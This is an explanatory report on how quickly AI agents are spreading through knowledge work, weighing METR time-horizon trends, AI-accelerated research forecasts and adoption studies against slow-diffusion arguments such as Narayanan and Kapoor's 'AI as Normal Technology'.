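# How fast AI agents are taking up knowledge work, and what early deployments show

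## What AI agents are, when they were released, and what "fast" and "slow" mean

An AI agent is a program, built on a generative model, that plans and carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Companies began to offer agents widely in 2025, first to programmers and then to office workers in general. Researchers, economists and the companies themselves disagree about how far and how soon agents will change knowledge work, which is paid work whose main product is information, such as programming, teaching, analysis, writing and advice. Some expect agents to take over much of this work within a few years, while others expect this to take decades. They disagree partly about the facts and partly because they use "agent", "adoption" and "transition" to mean different things.

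### From model to assistant to agent

Each of these products is built on a generative model, which takes in text, and often images or sound, and produces text in response. The model cannot open a file, run a program or press a button on its own. Those abilities come from the software that a company builds around it, and "assistant" and "agent" describe two ways of building that software.

An AI agent carries out the steps of a task itself, while an assistant gives answers or suggestions and leaves each step to a person. For example, suppose a programmer has to fix an online shop that charges sales tax twice whenever a customer uses a discount code.

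With only the model, the programmer could paste in the faulty code and get back a plausible rewrite that might or might not be right. GitHub's Copilot, the earliest popular assistant, put this inside her code editor. According to SiliconANGLE's *GitHub's AI-powered developer assistant Copilot is now available to all programmers* (2022), Copilot suggested the next line, and sometimes a whole block, as the developer typed. She still has to find the file that contains the fault, put her cursor in the right place and start typing the fix. She accepts or rejects Copilot's suggestions, then tests the result herself.

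ChatGPT moved the exchange into a chat window, and OpenAI's launch post included a sample conversation about this kind of job (OpenAI, 2022). A user pastes in code that does not work, and ChatGPT asks for more context. The user mentions a channel (a link through which parts of a program pass data to each other), and ChatGPT suggests that the channel might never close and supplies a line to close it. But the pasted code already contained an instruction to close the channel, and the new line misspelled the channel's name. Running the program would have revealed the misspelling in seconds, but ChatGPT could not run anything, so the user had to do that step, as well as all the others.

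An agent runs this loop itself. *Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle* (Bhati, 2026), a review of coding tools, describes programs that read a whole repository (a project's complete body of code), plan changes across several files, run the tests, revise the code when a test fails, and deliver a finished change. In the tax example, the programmer describes the fault or forwards the customer's complaint, then does something else. The agent usually returns a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues review before it joins the shared code. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* describes one of the newest agents, a model that can work for days on loosely defined engineering problems and direct a thousand or more subagents (further agents working on parts of the job). Anthropic sells this model, and the description is based on the company's own testing.

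The software around the model matters a good deal. In October 2023, researchers at Princeton published SWE-bench, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks used to score models) of 2,294 real issues from twelve open-source projects. To solve an issue, a system must find the right files, write a fix and pass tests it has not seen. At first, no system solved more than about 2%. The same group then built SWE-agent, a set of structured commands for navigating, editing and testing code. According to Bhati, this raised the rate to 12.5% with the same underlying model.

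Autonomy is the amount of work an agent does between one human check or instruction and the next. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, by jeremyzyang, compares two products from the AI company Perplexity, an assistant named Search and an agent named Computer. It uses 10,000 pairs of sessions in which the same user gave both products a nearly identical request. In the median pair, the agent did roughly 40 times as much machine work as the assistant. It also stopped to consult the user in 38% of sessions, compared with 0.8% for the assistant, and most of the agent's pauses were requests for approval. An agent can therefore do a lot of work while still checking in often, because how much it could do alone is separate from how much its user permits.

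Assistant and agent are ways of working, and one product can offer both. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) record that in September 2026 the company began making all the capabilities of its office agent, Cowork, available from an ordinary chat. Users can now ask a quick question or request a finished report in the same place. A survey that asks people whether they "use AI" will count both uses as the same thing.

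### How old the tools are

GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, opened Copilot to all individual developers on 21 June 2022, a year after a limited preview (GitHub, 2022). OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 (HISTORY.com Editors, *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released*, 2025). GPT-4, a much stronger model that also ran inside ChatGPT, followed in March 2023.

Agents came later. According to Bhati, Anthropic first previewed Claude Code, its coding agent, in early 2025. Anthropic released Claude in Chrome, which operates a web browser, to all Max plan subscribers that November, after months of smaller tests. It released a preview of Cowork, which it describes as bringing Claude Code's abilities to knowledge work beyond coding, in January 2026.

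Two of the leading models are only weeks old. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) is dated 9 November. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 eight days later (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6.2 Astra for professional work*). GPT-6.2 has two versions, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* recommends Astra for the hardest projects and Sol for everyday work.

| Release | Kind of tool | Date | Age on 5 December 2026 |
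|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot, general release | Assistant (code completion) | 21 June 2022 | 4 years 5 months |
| ChatGPT | Assistant (chat) | 30 November 2022 | 4 years |
| GPT-4 | Model | March 2023 | 3 years 8 months |
| Claude Code, preview | Agent (coding) | Early 2025 | Under 2 years |
| Claude in Chrome, all Max subscribers | Agent (browsing) | 24 November 2025 | 1 year |
| Cowork, preview | Agent (general office work) | 12 January 2026 | Under 11 months |
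| Cowork, general release | Agent (general office work) | 9 April 2026 | Under 8 months |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Model | 9 November 2026 | 26 days |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Model | 17 November 2026 | 18 days |

A programmer could therefore have four years' experience with assistants and less than two with agents. An accountant or a teacher who started using Cowork on the day it launched has had it for less than a year. The underlying models change faster than the products. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, suspended access three days later, began restoring it on 1 July, replaced the model with Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and replaced that ten weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra. The Perplexity study covers 27 February to 27 May 2026, so its data predate all of these models, and most published studies lag further behind.

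### Four speeds

Arguments about whether AI is "moving fast" often run together four things that can move at different rates:

- how fast models improve
- how fast people take them up
- how fast people let them work alone
- how fast output and jobs change

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, makes a similar distinction. The report is itself a small piece of evidence on AI's use in knowledge work, since language models did most of the drafting and people directed and checked it. It separates when a capability first exists from when it is deployed in widely used products, and both from when it starts to have measurable effects on productivity, labour markets or security. For agents, it helps to split deployment into take-up and autonomy. If a firm gives every employee an agent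 but requires a person to approve each step, take-up is complete while autonomy is close to nil.

The first speed has been high. Bhati reports that scores on SWE-bench rose from 1.96% in October 2023 to 78.4% in April 2026. These figures somewhat overstate the rise, because the later scores come from a subset that OpenAI and the benchmark's makers had filtered for clear and solvable tasks. Other researchers measure the same speed by the length of task a model can complete. People have also taken up assistants quickly. Sarma and colleagues note that ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its release, although a count of users includes people who asked only one question.

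The first speed can be high while the last stays low, as in this invented example of a bank. Its programmers work 40 hours a week and spend 10 of them on bugs: 6 hours finding the fault and writing the repair, and 4 on review, testing and sign-off. A new agent cuts the 6 hours to 36 minutes, a tenfold gain that saves 5.4 hours, or 13.5% of the week, for a programmer who uses the agent on every bug. But only a third of the programmers use it, and the bank lets it work unattended on only half of the bugs. If the agent saves time only on those bugs, the average saving across all the programmers is 2.25% of the week. Programmers make up a twentieth of the bank's staff, so the agent saves about 0.11% of working hours across the whole bank.

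If a new model were ten times faster again, the 36 minutes would shrink to under 4, but the bank's saving would rise only from 0.11% to 0.12%. If every programmer used the old agent on every bug instead, the saving would rise sixfold, to nearly 0.7%. To save more than that, the bank would need agents that shorten the 4 hours of review or do the work of the other 95% of its staff.

American manufacturing experienced the same gap. Productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Sarma and colleagues cite that lag but warn against assuming that it will repeat. Companies can deliver software almost instantly over the internet, and sufficiently capable AI systems might help with their own deployment.

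The four speeds also explain how two forecasts that sound opposed can both come true. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a computer scientist who predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045. Their main definition of AGI is systems able to perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, personally believes that the company has already reached AGI, according to Axios in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Whether or not he is right, his claim is about the first speed, so the economist could accept it and still predict no major effect on labour until 2045.

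### What would count as fast or slow

Loose wording can shift a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues discuss, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The two descriptions sound nearly equivalent, but the median dates are 69 years apart. A usable definition has to name a quantity, a threshold and a date.

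A reasonable measure of agents' uptake is the share of knowledge work they do with little supervision. To calculate it, one would list the tasks knowledge workers did in 2025, weight each by the hours people spent on it that year, and find what share of those hours went to tasks that agents now do. "Little supervision" can mean that a person steps in at most once per piece of work that would have taken a skilled human a full day.

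A fast transition means that this share reaches one half by the end of 2030. A slow transition means that it is still below one half at the end of 2044, about two decades after the first widely used agents. The actual outcome will quite possibly fall between the two, and would then count as neither fast nor slow. The cut-offs are arbitrary, and 40% or 2032 would serve about as well, but setting specific numbers lets both sides check their predictions.

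The fast and slow paths should be distinguishable by 2028, even though real technologies do not spread at a steady rate. Suppose, for illustration, that the share is 2% today. To reach one half by the end of 2030, it would have to double every ten or eleven months. On the slow path, it would double about every four years, or more slowly.

The fourth speed provides a second check. If agents did half of all knowledge work and people spent the freed hours on work of equal value, output per human hour in knowledge occupations would roughly double. Doubling over four years would mean growth of about 19% a year, which no statistical office could miss. Over eighteen years, growth would be about 4% a year, still high by past standards but much easier to attribute to other causes. If employers cut staff instead, the change would show up in employment.

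### Three terms from the studies

Much of the evidence on AI at work and in education comes from experiments, and the better ones are randomised trials, in which researchers choose at random who uses a tool. With enough people, the two groups start out alike on average, so a later difference between them can be attributed to the tool. Without random assignment, keen or skilled people tend to take up a new tool first, and a comparison then mixes their skill with the tool's effect.

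The Perplexity study matched nearly identical requests from the same user to keep the person and the task constant, a sensible substitute when researchers cannot use random assignment. jeremyzyang reports that the agent cut the time for a task by 87% and its cost by 94%, compared with a person doing the remaining steps by hand with the assistant's help. The researchers estimated the person's time from the agent's logged actions instead of measuring it, and compared the result with a language model's estimates and with 25 interviews. They advise treating the reductions as approximate orders of magnitude. The users were also early adopters, who may get more out of an agent than their colleagues will.

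A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. Researchers use it as a common unit to compare effects on tests with different scales. If exam scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, an effect of 0.2 standard deviations is 3 points, enough to move a student from the middle of a group of 100 up about eight places.

An unassisted test is an exam that students take without AI. It is needed to show what they have learned, because a student who practises with an AI assistant may hand in excellent exercises and learn little from them. Scores earned with the assistant measure the student and the software together.

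## The case for a fast transition

People who expect agents to take over much of knowledge work within a few years usually rely on four claims:

- the tasks that agents can finish are getting longer exponentially
- a company with one capable agent can run thousands of copies of it
- agents can do much of the work of installing agents
- AI that does AI research speeds up all of this

The arguments about longer tasks and faster research concern how quickly models improve. Even once a firm has an excellent agent, few of its staff may use it, and the arguments about copying and self-installation concern how quickly adoption follows.

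*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, makes one of the boldest forecasts: a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. A fast transition requires agents to do only half of knowledge work by the end of 2030, but they must actually be doing it by then, whereas the forecast covers only what AI will be able to do.

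### How METR measures the length of a task

Much of the argument rests on one graph from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, researchers, engineers and businesspeople constantly repost it, often to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. The graph plots each model's time horizon against its release date. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human needs for the task.

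*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks. Sixty-six tasks, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person 30 seconds or less. Another 97, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, take between a minute and about 30 hours. One 56-minute task is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. The other seven are eight-hour machine learning research projects.

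The researchers first timed people doing the tasks. They hired professionals with about five years' experience on average, recorded their screens, and paid bonuses for finishing and for beating the others' times. METR's own staff did the shortest tasks. In all, they used more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. For most tasks, the human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does. For times of 30 minutes and two hours, the geometric mean is one hour and the ordinary average is 75 minutes.

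They then ran each agent about eight times on every task and scored each run automatically as a success or a failure. Finally, they fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that turns the length of a task into a probability of success:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and h and β are fitted for each agent. β sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The formula uses logarithms so that going from one minute to two counts as the same step as going from four hours to eight.

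The curve for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had the longest horizon at the time, put success at 50% on 59-minute tasks (h) and 80% on tasks of about 15 minutes. These two points imply that halving a task's length roughly doubles the odds of success. The odds are even on a one-hour task, two to one in favour on a half-hour task, and eight to one against on an eight-hour task, a success rate of about 11%.

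The horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person, so an agent with a two-hour horizon does not necessarily work for two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. It also likens the human times to those of a new hire or freelancer, since the people METR timed were new to the projects.

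A model can succeed consistently on some tasks near its 50% horizon and fail consistently on others. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's older task set. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### From one hour to 27 hours

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues fitted a line to the horizons of models released from 2019 to early 2025 and found that the horizon had doubled every 212 days, or about seven months. The paper's revised version gives GPT-2, released in 2019, a horizon of two seconds.

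In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded the set to 228 tasks. The doubling time over the whole period was about 196 days, the same as on the old tasks just before the change, but it was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) had already estimated that the doubling time fell from 185 days in 2024 to 135 in 2025.

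The first five rows below come from METR's January release. The last comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) by Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
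| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

In January, Cotra forecast a best horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026. After seeing the result for Opus 4.6, she raised the forecast to over 100 hours.

METR's latest report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), estimates that time horizons on new, harder tasks with checkable answers double about every 3.6 months, and that the longest for public models are up to 27 hours. At that rate, horizons grow tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold when they doubled every seven months. METR also tried more open-ended tasks, and models did less well on those that called for judgement (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated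 Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

Going from about one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026 takes about 4.75 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months.

METR's figure is shorter because it is the slope of a line fitted to many models, while the 4.2 months depends only on the two end points. A line that doubles every 3.6 months and reaches 27 hours in November 2026 would have been at about 34 minutes in March 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at about an hour, was well above that line, and Kwa and colleagues noted at the time that it was also above the long-run trend. Starting from a model ahead of the trend makes growth look slower. The two figures are still compatible, because 34 minutes is just inside METR's interval for that model. The end points also come from different sets of tasks, so the 4.2 months is a rough check at best.

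Kwa and colleagues used a horizon of 167 hours, or one working month, as a milestone. They reasoned that new employees often start to be useful after about a month, so an agent with a one-month horizon might be able to learn a job's background as a new employee does. Going from 27 hours to 167 takes 2.63 more doublings. If each takes 3.6 months, agents would reach the milestone after nine and a half months, in early September 2027. With a doubling time of 4.2 months, they would reach it in late October 2027, and with seven months, around the start of June 2028.

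All three dates are earlier than the original paper's range of late 2028 to early 2031. On the seven-month trend, the horizon would now be about seven hours.

The September 2027 date assumes that the doubling time holds for nine more months and that the pattern seen in day-long tasks extends to month-long ones. Kwa and colleagues wrote that training models specifically to act as agents or automating AI research could speed up the trend, while limits on computing power could slow it down. Even if the date is right, an agent would succeed only half the time on software tasks that take people new to the project a month.

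### How well the trend holds up

Most of the tasks are now too easy for the best models. In METR's January set, only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just five of those, and the times for the rest were estimates. Cotra counted 19 software tasks in the set with estimated times above eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. When an agent passes most of the hardest tasks available, the data can rule out a short horizon but not a very long one. This is why the interval for Opus 4.6 extends to 66 hours. In May 2026, METR added a warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

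The November report added much longer tasks, which helps, but measuring how long humans take to complete a task takes more work as tasks lengthen. METR typically collects about four attempts per task, so a single 27-hour task requires more than 100 hours of skilled work, and some of the attempts will fail.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much METR's results depend on the human completion times, which METR's analysis had treated as exact. With the uncertainty in those times carried through to the final results, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less stable. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

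An error of that size, a factor of 2.3, would move the forecast date of the one-month milestone by only a little over four months, at 3.6 months per doubling. An error in the growth rate would matter more. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, though he could not test this. If so, the human times for long tasks are too short, and the horizon has grown even faster than METR estimates.

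Other critics question whether equal steps on the graph represent equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data for 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that tasks of between two and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. A model therefore needs only a small improvement to go from three-minute tasks to 30-minute ones, but a much larger one to go from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

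Above 30 minutes, the relationship is nearly linear over the range METR has tested, so the finding casts more doubt on the early growth from GPT-4's few minutes than on recent growth. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend. They warn that longer tasks could contain another flat stretch, where horizons would jump without much real improvement, or an unusually steep one, where horizons could stall while models kept getting better.

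*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) extends this objection, arguing that no measure of AI capability has units like degrees Celsius, which represent the same amount of heat anywhere on the scale. If this is right, exponential growth in task length does not show that capability itself is growing exponentially. The case for a fast transition can still hold, since employers care about which tasks an agent can do. But they would need to know that an agent with a 160-hour horizon is useful for a month of their own work.

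The choice of software tasks is the most serious problem with applying the graph to knowledge work as a whole. Companies improve models partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results and works best where a computer can check them. Epoch AI, a research group, looked for a recent acceleration in AI progress and found it mainly in programming and mathematics, where checking is easy. It warns that progress may not have sped up as much in other kinds of work.

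METR reports similar exponential trends in other fields, but from very different starting points. It expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. The measure barely works in some fields. Nguyen and Fithian report that when METR tried to apply it to understanding videos, the time a person needed was a poor guide to whether the AI would succeed. They cite another study that found the same weak link across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

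There is strong evidence that AI agents' time horizons on checkable software tasks are growing rapidly, though their exact lengths are uncertain. This evidence includes no comparable figure for accounting or legal work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that even research work inside OpenAI and Google shows far shorter horizons than extrapolations of METR's graph imply.

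### Many copies, working together

Training a model is expensive, but each extra copy then costs only the computing power to run it. A firm that spends five years training a tax adviser, by contrast, gets only one. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made this argument in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He expected that the computers used to train a powerful model could afterwards run millions of copies of it, which could work on separate tasks or collaborate as people do. He called the result a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

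Extra copies of an AI agent do not help with a job that only one worker can do at a time, but Cotra argues that this limit matters less as projects get longer. Several people cannot usefully share an hour of debugging, because each action depends on the one before. A simple browser game that takes one person a day is somewhat easier to divide, though its parts constantly affect each other. A month-long project is often quicker with several people, and projects that take years of work nearly always consist of smaller pieces.

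If most long projects are collections of shorter ones, agents that can consistently do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size. Some would manage and divide up the work, others would do the pieces, and all would keep records good enough that no agent had to hold the whole project in memory. This would make the one-month horizon less of a barrier than it seems.

Cotra doubts that this will fully work. People on a large project benefit from understanding all of it, and she suggests that splitting a six-month project into parts that workers could do without that understanding might itself take two months. But she thinks it could work for a surprisingly large class of software projects, because agents are cheap and can write far more documentation than people would have the patience for. Agents have already built a web browser and a compiler (a program that translates code into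 instructions a computer can run). Each would take a person weeks or months, though both had unusually precise specifications.

The argument also depends on agents being reliable, which a 50% horizon does not establish. Suppose a project has ten pieces and an agent has a 50% chance of completing each one. If the agents work independently and nobody checks them, the chance of completing all ten is 1 in 1,024. If a cheap test catches each failure and another copy retries the piece until it succeeds, the project takes about 20 attempts on average, which may be worthwhile.

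But copies of the same model tend to fail on the same tasks. Nguyen and Fithian looked at sets of repeated runs by the same model on the same task. In 83% of the sets, the runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if the runs had been independent. Running more copies therefore adds a lot of labour on tasks the model can already do, and much less on those it cannot.

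### Agents that help with their own installation

Take-up is usually slow because new tools take a lot of work to adopt. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that firms would find agents much easier to adopt than chatbots. A chatbot is hard to build into a firm's work because someone has to redesign the work around it. Aschenbrenner expected agents to use a computer the way a remote employee does. Such a "drop-in remote worker", as he called it, could join the firm's message channels, open its existing software and start on a task.

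When a firm automates its invoice handling with ordinary software, its staff or a contractor must connect the program to the accounts, clean up old records, test the system and write instructions for its users. An agent could do most of this itself. It could read the manuals, write the connecting code and test the system on last year's invoices. As agents improve, installing them gets cheaper, so firms should adopt them faster.

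Someone would still have to give the agent access to the bank account, settle who is responsible for a wrong payment, and persuade the auditors. Suppose installation takes 12 months, with nine for technical work and three for approvals and contracts. An agent that did the technical work ten times faster would cut the total to 3.9 months, but another tenfold gain would only cut it to about 3.1. The argument is therefore strongest for firms held back mainly by a shortage of engineers, and weak for a hospital or a bank held back mainly by the need for permission. Aschenbrenner was also writing before companies offered agents widely, so his claim was a prediction about products that customers had barely tried.

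### AI research that speeds itself up

AI research is knowledge work, and much of it is programming, where agents are strongest. If agents make the research faster, better agents arrive sooner and speed up the research again. The AI Futures Project places more weight on this feedback loop than on anything else.

Lifland and colleagues start from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. They stress that speeding up progress by 1.7 times is a much bigger change than making employees 1.7 times as productive. Research also depends on computing power for experiments, which doesn't increase when employees become more productive.

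They then forecast when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive. By this they mean, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. All of the authors now think this will probably happen in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They compared several methods:

- Extending the recent growth in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to investigate, gives July or September 2027.
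- Extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated gives late 2027.
- Extending the productivity gains that staff report gives mid-2028.
- Their full model includes feedback, and it gives a median of February 2027 when they keep only the runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up now.

The three extrapolations leave out any further acceleration from AI but still give dates in 2027 or 2028, so the forecast depends less on that feedback than it first appears. However, the methods rely on much of the same recent evidence, so their agreement is weaker support than four separate studies would be. METR's assessment was the biggest single reason the forecasters changed their minds, but METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up at Anthropic between 1.3 and 3 times. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

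Less than three months earlier, the group's most aggressive model-based forecast had put the probability of a speed-up of 1.7 times or more by November 2026 below 4%. The group concludes that AI is moving faster than it expected. METR's estimate may instead be too high, and outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right while the key evidence is secret.

The time horizon shows how much long-range forecasts depend on feedback. Suppose that the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each one after it takes 10% less time than the one before. Any number of doublings would then take no more than 36 months in total, so in theory the horizon would exceed any length by November 2029. In practice, shortages of chips or electricity would probably prevent this. Research might also get harder as the easy discoveries run out, in which case each doubling could take 10% longer than the one before.

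| How doubling times change | Months from 27 hours to a working month (167 hours) | Months from 27 hours to a working year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Each is 10% shorter than the last | 8.7 | 17 |
| All take 3.6 months | 9.5 | 22 |
| Each is 10% longer than the last | 10.3 | 29 |

The three paths reach the one-month milestone within seven weeks of each other, and METR's measurements are too noisy to detect a gap that small. The gap grows to a year by the time the paths reach the milestone of one working year.

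## The case for a slow transition, and where the two sides part

Most people who expect a slow transition accept that models are improving quickly, but argue that knowledge work changes only as fast as the people and organisations that do it, and that better models speed this up only a little. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI's transformative economic effects to take decades. A separate argument is that models still lack abilities people need in a job, above all learning from experience. Even if AI companies fixed this soon, it would not weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's argument.

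Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to describe even major technologies such as electricity and the internet. They expect AI to spread through the economy much as those did, with people staying in control of it.

### From invention to everyday use

Narayanan and Kapoor separate four stages:

- **Invention:** researchers develop new methods, such as large language models.
- **Innovation:** companies turn the methods into products that people can use.
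- **Adoption:** a person, team or firm decides to use a product.
- **Diffusion:** use spreads through society, which may require new laws, new norms and differently organised firms.

Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference apply similar stages to programming. Language models are the invention, an AI code editor is the product, and individuals who use it to make simple apps are the early adopters. For the last stage, adaptation, the slides give the example of "extreme personalization", presumably software made to suit a single user.

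Each stage has its own speed limit. Companies that build products have to find out how they fail in real use, and they have to go more slowly when failures do more harm. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself, since losing a game does no harm. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better driving allowed more realistic tests and those tests produced better data, but it took more than two decades because companies could only widen the tests gradually. Office agents are somewhere in between. Booking the wrong flight is much less dangerous than crashing a car, but few firms would let an agent learn by making such mistakes with customers.

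Much of what an organisation knows is also unwritten. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect developers to repeat the loop in each industry, and for complex tasks perhaps in each firm. Privacy rules and firms' caution limit how much developers can use one customer's experience to improve the product for others.

Adoption takes time because people have to change their habits. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study that found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. The study estimated a labour productivity gain of 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Both ends of that range imply a gain of about 25% for each hour of use, so the total was small because people used the tools so little. These figures are more than two years old and mostly describe assistants.

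Diffusion is slowest where mistakes do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment. Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this largely to safety, since complex models' failures are harder to anticipate.

Those who argue for a slow transition also expect people to move to new tasks as AI makes the old ones cheap. This matters for employment, but it does not rule out a fast transition. Agents could do half the work people did in 2025 while most of those people had jobs doing something else.

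### The sepsis tool

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example of a model that failed in use is a sepsis warning model built by Epic, which makes software for medical records. Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection, and patients do better if doctors catch it early. The model seemed accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

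One of the model's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. In old records this predicts sepsis very well, because doctors who suspect sepsis order antibiotics. But a warning is useful only before the doctor suspects sepsis, when there is no prescription yet. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a study that fits this explanation, in which the model did no better than a coin toss when researchers gave it only data from before patients received treatment or tests.

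The example is better evidence about testing than about slow adoption. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care* reports that 170 hospitals and care providers had started using the tool since 2017, and that it did not need US Food and Drug Administration approval. Hospitals adopted it quite readily, and outsiders discovered the problem later. If firms treat agents the same way, they could adopt them quickly but get useful results much later. The tool was also much narrower than an agent, so its particular mistake may not recur.

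A different sepsis tool, at Duke University's hospital, shows how much human work a useful product can require. Elish and Watkins followed its introduction, in research summarised by the Social Science Research Council. The nurses who responded to the tool's warnings had to be tactful when presenting patients' risk scores to doctors, because the new routine went against the usual hierarchy. An agent could perhaps have written the tool's software, but doctors would still have had to listen to the nurses.

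### What the authors say now

Kapoor and Narayanan have since moved somewhat towards the fast side's view of what AI can do. In *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* (May 2026), Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues criticised Google for withholding the code and logs that outsiders would need to check its claim. But they accepted that evidence was growing that agents could work on certain tasks for very long periods with almost no help.

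Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They also take seriously the possibility of recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI speeds up AI research, and plan regular tests for signs of it. In their first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that agents had written. Kapoor and colleagues still think that human and organisational change, more than capability, will set the pace of AI's effects on society.

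Kapoor and colleagues illustrate this with medicine. Some people predict that superintelligence will quickly cure nearly all diseases. Others reply that AI may speed up the discovery of drugs, but clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the reply but want the discussion to go further, to whether computer simulation could replace some of the testing and how regulators could work differently. If governments and firms took this advice, the transition would speed up, so the forecast partly depends on whether they do.

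The change is smaller than it looks, because the 2025 essay already said that its argument would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast, though it considered a gradual increase in automated AI research more likely than a sudden leap. Some readers took the disappointing launch of GPT-5 as support for the essay, but *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) suggested that they might have misunderstood it. By the same reasoning, an impressive model does not count against the essay. Only evidence about products, adoption, autonomy and output can test the argument, and its vague timescale makes testing harder. The 2025 essay says "decades", while the four theses that sum up the 2026 position give no period.

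### Factories and electricity

The expectation that the transition will take decades rests on history, especially that of electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor draw on the economic historian Paul David. In his 1990 paper *The Dynamo and the Computer*, David asked why computers had done so little for productivity, and answered that electricity had once looked just as disappointing. Nearly 40 years passed between Thomas Edison's first central power station, in 1882, and clear gains in the productivity statistics.

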